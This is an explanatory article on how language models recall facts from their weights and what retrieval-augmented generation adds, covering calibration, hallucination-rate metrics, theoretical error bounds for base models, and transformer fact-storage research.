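# Factual recall in language models and what retrieval adds to it

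## How language models answer factual questions, with and without a search index

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers build one by training a neural network on a very large collection of documents. The trained model can answer questions about who wrote a novel or when a war ended, although nobody entered those facts one by one. The model stores these facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call this store parametric memory. A closed-book answer is one the model produces from its weights alone, without documents or search.

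A language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software fetches passages from the web or from a searchable store of documents, called an index, and gives them to the model before it answers. Both methods can produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that the model presents as fact. Researchers disagree about which method is more reliable, and their disagreement centers on how each one works.

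### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is ...", a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "Canberra" might get 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.05, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

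During training the sentence comes from a real document, so the next token is already there. If it is "Canberra", the loss (the number that training reduces) is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If the document continues with "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly, so that the token in the document would have received more probability. Over a whole body of text this is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

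$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training distribution $p$, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to it. For a model that predicts one token at a time, $\log \hat p(x)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This stage of training is called pretraining, and the model it produces is called a base model.

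The formula does not refer to truth. In course slides from Vassar College (2025), the "correct" next word is the one that occurs in the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, also explains that statements in the training data carry no true or false labels and that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language.

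Suppose that 100 documents contain the sentence about Australia, and that 95 continue with "Canberra" and 5 with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" probability $q$ and "Sydney" the remainder, its average loss is $-0.95 \ln q - 0.05 \ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.95$. A model that put all the probability on "Canberra" would always give the correct capital, but its loss on the five "Sydney" documents would be infinite. In their lecture notes *Large Language Models*, Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024) state the general rule that, with enough cases of the same context and different continuations, the model learns the distribution of the continuations.

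Training therefore favors true answers only indirectly. Most documents that name Australia's capital name the right city, so a model that has learned the fact predicts them better. When a fact appears only once in the training data, or never, the model has no majority to follow and usually no pattern from which to infer the fact. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for base models from such cases. The answer also depends on how tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a model that gives "Sydney" a 5% probability will occasionally produce it when sampling is used.

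Matching the distribution of text has a useful side effect called calibration, which means that the probabilities a model gives to answers agree with how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models should have a similar property. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts it rates as likely, rescaling those probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum of the loss has no such error. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold between likely and unlikely texts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested calibration on the meaning of answers, regardless of their wording. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models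 with a billion parameters or fewer.

### What post-training changes

Few people use a base model directly. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are also ordinary text. Developers therefore add post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on example requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning changes the training target from likely text to text that scores well. The model generates answers, people or grading programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

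Post-training can reward accuracy directly if the graders check facts. It can also teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models copy from their training data.

Instruction tuning tends to damage calibration, however. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, brought the increase to 15.8%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to how benchmarks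 are scored. Most give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Scoring cannot fully explain poor calibration, though, because *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also found it in base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems before answering, and those models were underconfident.

### Giving the model documents to read

A RAG system does much of its work before anyone asks a question. Software first splits the documents into passages, since whole documents are too long to compare with a question or to give to the model in large numbers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that named the technique, Lewis, Perez and colleagues split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

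Next, a separate neural network, the encoder, converts each passage into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Training arranges the vectors so that a question lies close to passages that answer it. When a question arrives, an encoder converts it into a vector too, and the system scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question about Australia's capital becomes (0.8, 0.6), a passage on Canberra with the vector (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02. A passage on the Sydney Opera House with the vector (0.1, 0.15) scores 0.17.

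Comparing a question with 21 million vectors one at a time would be slow, so the index stores them in a structure that lets the software find close matches without checking every vector, though it sometimes misses one. An index can also work without embeddings, as with BM25, a much older method that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that a well-configured BM25 index could match or exceed published embedding-based systems on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, when a capable model ran the searches. The paper does not claim that this result holds for every collection.

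The system then takes the top *k* passages, where *k* is a small number such as 5 or 10. Many systems rerank the passages first. A cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and a passage together, measures relevance more finely than a comparison of separately computed vectors, but it is too slow to run over a whole index. One set-up in *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) used BM25 to fetch 1,000 passages and a cross-encoder to reorder them, then passed only the top three to the language model.

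In the last step, the model generates an answer. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current arrangement, in which software joins five retrieved passages, adds the question after them, and gives the whole text to the model. The model then predicts one token after another, just as it does closed-book, but a passage about Canberra makes "Canberra" a more probable continuation. The same document can serve as training text or be added to the prompt when the question arrives. Singh and colleagues, for example, drew their training text and their index from the same collection.

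### From one search to many

The 2020 system combined its passages differently. Lewis and colleagues calculated the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by summing over the retrieved passages $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The factor $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the retriever's probability for the passage, which grows with the exponential of the inner product. The product over the answer's tokens is the probability that the generator writes the answer after reading that one passage. With the two passages above, the retriever's probabilities are 0.70 for the Canberra passage and 0.30 for the Opera House passage. If the generator gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 after the first passage and 0.80 after the second, the answer's total probability is 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.93. A variant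 of the formula sums over the passages separately at each token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together, without telling the system which passage to find. The generator's own weights still contributed to its answers: on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

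Later systems dropped the sum. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), a successor called FiD let the generator attend to all the passages at once, and placing them together in the prompt has the same effect.

Today's assistants can do more than run a single search with the user's own words. Microsoft offers developers a quick mode that forwards the user's query once and an "agentic" mode in which the model analyzes the results and determines whether to keep searching. Google says its Gemini models first assess whether a search would improve the answer, then write one or more queries. Anthropic's Claude can repeat the process several times within one request, and OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page and search inside it. Deep research products, which *SearchArt* (2026) surveys, also plan a line of inquiry, revise assumptions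 and write a report.

Much now depends on the model's own decisions about searching, which vary widely. Pezzuti and colleagues logged the searches of two versions of one open search agent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The 7-billion-parameter version made about 21,700 searches for some 7,300 answers. The 3-billion-parameter version made 284 searches for about 7,400 answers, so it nearly always answered closed-book even though it could search. Agents also differ in how they react to bad results. When *DeepStress* (2026) gave agents untrustworthy documents, some began to name a particular source or website in their queries, while others hardly adapted.

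Parametric memory also helps with retrieval. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) points out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently.

### Four properties of an answer

People who call an answer reliable may mean several things. An answer is correct if it matches the facts. It is supported if its accompanying source states or implies the claim, even if the source is wrong. It is calibrated if its confidence level matches how often the model is right at that level, which can only be judged over many answers. It is up to date if the information behind it includes the latest change.

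An invented example shows how the properties differ. Maria Lund ran a town library until 2023, Paul Okoro ran it from 2023 to 2025, and Lund returned in January 2026. In December 2026, a user asks a model who runs the library. In past answers, the model was right 70% of the time when it reported 99% confidence, and 60% of the time when it reported 60%. Each of the four answers below has exactly one of the properties.

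| Answer | Basis | Correct | Supported | Calibrated | Up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lund", 99% sure | Weights, from text of 2022; no source | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Okoro", 99% sure | News article of 2024 naming Okoro as head | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Okoro", 60% sure | Weights, from text of 2024; no source | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Weiss", 99% sure | Current staff page: Lund is head, Weiss is deputy | No | No | No | Yes |

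The answer that links to the 2024 article is probably the most deceptive, because a user who follows the link will find the claim there. Links also may not show everything the model read, since OpenAI notes that its search tool often consults more sources than the answer cites.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes benchmarks that test what a model recalls from its weights, how faithful it is to a supplied text, or whether it can use search to find fresh information. A good score on one kind of benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others.

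### Counting errors and abstentions

Suppose a model takes a closed-book test of 100 questions. It answers 50 correctly, answers 20 wrongly and abstains on 30. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answered correctly, is 50%, and its abstention rate is 30%. The hallucination rate, in the sense that Jackson and colleagues use, looks only at the questions the model did not get right and asks how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

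$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{abstained}} = \frac{20}{20 + 30} = 40\%$$

Their full formula also counts partially correct answers in the denominator.

A second model that never abstains might get 55 questions right and 45 wrong. Its accuracy is higher than the cautious model's, but it gives more than twice as many false answers, and its hallucination rate is 100%. As a compromise, Haas and colleagues use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The cautious model has the higher F1 score, at 59% against 55%. The hallucination rate can also mislead, since a model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would score 100% too, so it should be reported alongside accuracy.

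OpenAI's 2025 article uses "rate of hallucination" in a second sense, to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it lists a rate of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52% of questions, and 75% for the older o4-mini, which abstained on 1%. By the definition above, the same results give hallucination rates of about 33% and 99%. The two models had almost equal accuracy, at 22% and 24%.

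### Four views of the problem

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues restate the view that next-token training makes some errors unavoidable in base models, and that accuracy-based scoring then rewards models for guessing when they could abstain. Some researchers are more optimistic that a model's weights can store and return facts well enough for most purposes. Others want facts kept in an external index, where people can inspect and replace them, while skeptics of that approach reply that retrieval only moves the errors to the search or to the reading of what it finds. These groups disagree about whether the facts a model gets wrong are missing from its weights or merely hard to recall, and about whether a model can tell which facts it lacks. They also disagree about how much retrieval adds, what a model does when a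 source contradicts its memory, how often cited sources support the answers, and whether checking answers against sources makes the answers more trustworthy.

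## The case that next-token training makes some false answers unavoidable

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will produce some false statements even if every document in its training data is true. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang did this work at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

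The claim needs a proof because some language models make no false statements. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that recites a random document from an error-free training set. But both predict new text badly, and pretraining selects for good prediction. A model that matched the true distribution of text exactly would also make no errors, but learning that distribution would take an impossibly large training set. The proof therefore has to show that a model that predicts well after training on a finite amount of text has some minimum error rate. The error rate is the fraction of all the model's outputs, including abstentions, that are false.

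### Judging statements and generating them

The proof compares generating statements with an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. In this task, a classifier labels each plausible statement as valid or an error. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution $p$, so these are all valid. The other half come uniformly at random from $E$, the set of plausible false statements.

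Any language model can serve as the classifier. If the model's probability for a statement, $\hat p(x)$, is greater than $1/|E|$, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The threshold is the probability each false statement would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over them. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

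The left side is the model's error rate when it generates text. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the model misclassifies, $V$ is the set of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the gap between the total probability the model gives to $T$ and the total probability of $T$ in the training distribution.

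The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misclassify. Each false statement above the threshold makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The model generates valid statements below the threshold too rarely. If it gives the right total probability to everything below the threshold, the probability missing from valid statements there must go to false ones. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ allows for the small probability that the valid statements below the threshold still receive.

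When a person's birthday is absent from the training data, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365, though one date is right and 364 are wrong. That probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels all 365 dates as errors. It is wrong only about the true date, but the true date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

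The same inequality covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. Better models or methods can fix some of these, but they cannot supply a birthday that was never in the data. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two prompts are equally common, its error rate on them is at least 50%. Models with a longer context easily avoid this mistake. Better methods can also fix letter counting, which is difficult for models because they read tokens instead of letters. In the preprint's example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one.

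### Why training keeps the calibration term small

With a large $\delta$ the bound would be empty, but training keeps $\delta$ small, because rescaling the model's probabilities would otherwise lower its loss. If we multiply the probability of every statement in $T$ by a number $s$ and then restore the total to 1, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr)$$

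At $s = 1$ the slope of this function is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If the statements in $T$ make up 70% of the training distribution but the model assigns them a total probability of 60%, the slope is −0.1, so raising $s$ slightly lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when $s$ is about 1.56, which raises the model's total probability for $T$ to 70%.

This reasoning assumes that the network can make such an adjustment and that training has come close to a minimum. It also uses the loss over the whole distribution of text, which may not fall when the loss on the training documents does. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found that repeating training data three or five times raised a model's calibration error on new examples. Post-training can also increase $\delta$. The preprint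 reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

### Facts that appear only once

To turn the inequality into a number, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Each prompt has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of equally likely candidates. For example, a prompt might ask for a particular person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. The training data in this setup contain no wrong answers, though they may contain abstentions.

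The minimum error rate then depends on the singleton rate, which is the fraction of the $N$ training examples that state a fact no other example states. Alan Turing devised this calculation to estimate the chance of meeting something new, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher records four robins, three sparrows, a wren, a finch and an owl, three of the ten sightings are of species seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate is a 30% chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. This works because if one of the ten sightings is hidden at random, the chance that its species is missing from the other nine is exactly 3 in 10. The next sighting is compared with ten others instead of nine, so its chance of being new is nearly the same. On average the estimate is too high by at most $1/N$, according to a result that Kalai and colleagues use in their supplement.

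Their proof applies this to facts. Training cannot depend on answers that the data do not contain, so we may imagine that chance picks those answers only after training has finished. Whatever labels the model's probabilities imply for an unseen person's 365 dates, the expected misclassification rate for that person is one half. Doubling it gives 1, so the model's error rate should be about as large as the share of new examples that state an unseen fact. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, estimates that share. The full result, which is the same in the preprint and in *Nature*, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

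$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

$E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$. The 2 in the numerator allows for two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points. The table uses a singleton rate of 20% and assumes perfect calibration. Its last column comes from a companion theorem about a model that memorizes every answer in the data and guesses at random on the rest. This model is calibrated, and the theorem gives an upper bound on its error rate that again holds with a probability of at least 99%.

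| Birthday examples | Finite-sample term | Minimum error rate | Ceiling for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | None (the bound is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The bound guarantees nothing below roughly 330,000 training examples and is weak at a million. At a billion, the two limits are nearly equal. The bound is weaker for small training sets because its finite-sample term allows for unlucky samples and looseness in the proof, not because a small training set protects a model from errors.

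The memorizing model also shows why adding abstentions to the training data does not eliminate false answers. If 40% of the examples about a person decline to give a birthday, a calibrated model that has never seen the date will decline 40% of the time and guess the other 60%. It matches the abstention rate in its training data but does not learn to abstain specifically when it lacks a fact.

The theorem is uninformative when the singleton rate is low. The capitals of countries, for example, appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Models have often invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but the theorem is uninformative here too. Authors and publishers list their articles on web pages, in CVs and in indexes, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors could result from a poor model.

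### The 2023 result and an experimental test

The link between singletons and false statements dates from 2023. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), considered a model that writes without a prompt. Their typical arbitrary fact is a social media post about who ate what, when, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes. In their bound, $m$ is the share of facts that appear once, $\mathrm{Mis}$ is a miscalibration term that compares probabilities at many levels, and $\eta$ is the chance that the bound fails:

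$$\text{err} \;\ge\; m - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents and $e^{-s}$ is a limit on the ratio of true to false statements. With a million documents and $\eta$ at 1%, the last term is 0.6 percentage points, much less than in the later theorem. But the ratio term for birthdays would be 3/364 divided by 0.01, or 0.82, which makes the bound uninformative at a singleton rate of 20%. The older result is therefore informative mainly where false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for meals. The 2025 paper made the ratio term manageable for birthdays and added prompts and abstentions.

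Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying how often facts appeared in training data. Their simplest experiments used film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models on 10,000 records at a time. These models choose each entry from the previous one alone, so they can join parts of two true records into a false one. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The false share rose only about half as much as the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

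Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with seven attributes each. The models again made more false statements when the data contained more singletons. To change calibration without changing the singleton rate, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in the training of T5-Small, with a singleton rate of 27.65%. The model became overconfident about a small set of facts and generated those more often, and its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on prompted questions stayed near its previous level, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

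The 40% figure should not be applied to current assistants. In the GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of most current language models, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. The experiments still support the theory's main prediction, that a model can state fewer falsehoods without learning more facts if it stops matching the frequencies in its data. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may favor the repeated facts even where they do not belong.

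### Any model that says something new

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors, at least under Kalai and Vempala's assumption that nothing in the data distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Suppose that at most $K$ statements are true and that $|U|$ plausible statements are absent from the data. Then, with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, an innovative model has a nonzero chance of producing a falsehood.

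The proof starts with any unseen statement that the model might generate. Every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and at most $K$ of them are, so this one is true with probability at most $K/|U|$. A second result is that if at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's new output is false. If new statements make up 10% of a model's output, its error rate would therefore be at least 9.8%. Under these assumptions, a model is certain to avoid errors only if it never generates a statement outside its training data.

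The paper's experiments add little evidence about factual accuracy. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of new output closely tracked the rate of bad output. But the human and AI judges assessed whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

The assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern is more important. A model that has learned to add can give the correct sum of two numbers it has never seen together, and Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their theorem. The answers to many questions are more predictable than birthdays but less predictable than sums. Uzunoglu and colleagues studied such questions by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and edits to DNA sequences with given effects. They prepared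 training sets in which 0 to 100% of the examples were singletons. A materials example counted as a singleton if no other example used the same set of elements, which is a looser criterion than a fact appearing only once.

With more singletons, both models found more of the correct answers that were absent from their training data. False proposals also rose in one materials test where the researchers counted them. According to their theory, if each new candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model should produce one falsehood per discovery. At 90%, it should produce one for every nine discoveries. The singleton rate therefore indicates how much remains unseen, but the share of a model's new output that is wrong depends on the patterns in the subject.

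### How far the argument reaches

The 2025 inequality holds for any language model, but only a model with a small $\delta$ has to hallucinate. A model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 for an unseen birthday. If the training examples always state the date, $\delta$ is also 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so the model can satisfy the inequality without ever making an error. Kalai and colleagues therefore write in the preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program that answers some questions using a fixed table and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

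In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence partly to tests that reward guessing. A post-trained model that abstains whenever it lacks a fact would be badly calibrated as measured by $\delta$, because its output would no longer match the text it learned from. Its stated confidence could still agree with its accuracy, which is what users usually need.

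The argument also holds regardless of the order in which a model produces words. Kalai and Vempala point out that predicting tokens and predicting whole documents are the same training objective, apart from the computation required. A system that produced entire documents at once would face the same minimum error rate if its developers fitted it to the same distribution. Next-token prediction leads to these errors only because it is how today's models learn that distribution.

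The bound is harder to apply to a particular commercial model because, as Das and Srivastava note, the training data are rarely available, so outsiders cannot count the singletons. The 20% in the birthday example is only an illustration. The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training data mention them. The error rate would be higher than the bound suggests for users who ask more often about obscure people, and lower for users who stick to famous ones.

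### Errors that grow with length

A different argument does blame the habit of producing one token after another. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, has made it in several talks. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gives the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

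$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

and calls the problem unfixable "without a major redesign". With $e$ at 1%, a 500-token answer would be correct only 0.7% of the time. At 0.1% it would be correct 61% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability halves about every 70 tokens in the first case and every 700 in the second. For a 90% chance of a correct answer over 1,000 tokens, a model could afford only about one error in 9,500 tokens.

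Miranda accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun has acknowledged that independence is an assumption. It appears next to the formula in slides from a New York University seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. LeCun also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

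Tokens in real text depend heavily on one another. If a model begins a biography with the right person, most of the later details become easier to predict, while a wrong birth year may lead to a wrong age. Errors therefore tend to cluster, so a long answer can be much more likely to be free of errors than the formula implies, even with the same average error rate.

The assumption that errors are permanent is weaker still. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a model reasoning in text can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. Suppose that at each token, a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of recovering. After many tokens, its chance of being on the right track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, instead of falling toward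 zero. An outside checker can also help, such as software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof and lets the model try again. Miranda treats the choice between the two formulas as a question for experiments, but long reasoning does not collapse the way LeCun's formula predicts. Uzunoglu and colleagues note, for example, that in 2026 frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

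The two arguments thus apply to different errors. LeCun's argument concerns errors that compound over long answers, and it largely doesn't apply to a model that can check and revise its work. A birthday takes only a few tokens to state, so errors have little room to compound. If the training data neither contain nor imply the date, further reasoning may lead the model to abstain, but it cannot recover the date.

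## The case that a model's weights can hold and return facts reliably

The birthday theorem limits what a model can do with facts that its training data omit or mention only once. But a large training set states many other facts hundreds or thousands of times, and researchers who are optimistic about parametric memory expect a model to learn them and return them on request.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

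Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors using two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

When a model processes the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie came from the city of", its early layers combine "Marie" and "Curie" into a representation of the physicist at the last token of the name. Feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers then add what the model has learned about Curie, such as "Polish", "radium" and "Warsaw". Meanwhile, the vector of the final "of" comes to encode, based on the preceding words, that a city of origin should come next. In later layers, attention at that final token extracts "Warsaw" from the enriched vector of the name.

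This account took shape between 2021 and 2023. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described a feed-forward network as a kind of lookup table:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector. Each row of $K$ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the function $f$ suppresses weak matches. When the pattern appears, the network adds the corresponding row of $V$ to the vector.

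Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls facts. They added noise to the vectors of a subject's name until the model lost the right answer, then restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring the vector from a middle layer at the last token of the name often brought the answer back. They made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing one matrix in such a layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers and used the resulting failures to work out the order of the steps in recall.

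Later work has kept this outline but suggests that storage is less tidy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where noise tests locate a fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced recall inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and used it to reach Austin. When the researchers substituted the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento. The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Models can therefore chain stored facts, and may reach one answer by several routes. The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

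### Why the wording of the training data matters

Recall of this kind works only if training has linked the fact to the subject's name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied when that happens. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, because a model that answers a question about Abraham Lincoln may have been trained on the same question from the web. Each of the 100,000 people had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. A program wrote each biography in six sentences, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

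In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the facts were always in the same order. After pretraining, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model had memorized the biographies, but its accuracy on the test questions could be close to zero, and a larger model or longer training did not fix this. Accuracy improved greatly when each person had several differently worded biographies, or when the sentence order varied.

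When a biography's sentences always come in the same order, the model can predict the university in the third sentence from the name, birth date and birth city together. Training therefore never requires it to predict the university from the name alone, but a question supplies only the name. If the university sentence sometimes comes first, the model has to learn a link from the name to the university.

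Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. After varied training, probes could predict a person's attributes almost entirely from the tokens of the name. Without the variation, the information was spread across the other words of the biography, and the model could not retrieve it when asked a question.

Adding questions to pretraining also helped, even when each person had only one biography. A model pretrained on all the biographies, plus questions about half of the people, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest. With more natural biographies written by Llama, Meta's language model, the figure was 77.7%. When only a group of "celebrities" had many varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people who had one.

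Developers can apply this to rare facts. Before training begins, a small model can reword a document, shuffle its sentences or translate it into French, so that a fact stated in only one document appears in many forms. The small model does not need to know the facts itself. However, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that repetition can worsen calibration. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained were also tiny by current standards, with at most 682 million parameters (individual weights). But the gap between storing and recalling a fact persists in much larger models. Dickson (2026), in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of tested facts, and Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* attributes many of their errors to failed recall.

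### How many facts fit

Researchers measure capacity in bits. A choice among $D$ equally likely values carries $\log_2 D$ bits, so a university chosen from a list of 300 takes about 8.2 bits. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on up to 20 million invented people. They used the accuracy of each model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This was consistently about 2 bits per parameter across different model sizes, model shapes and data formats.

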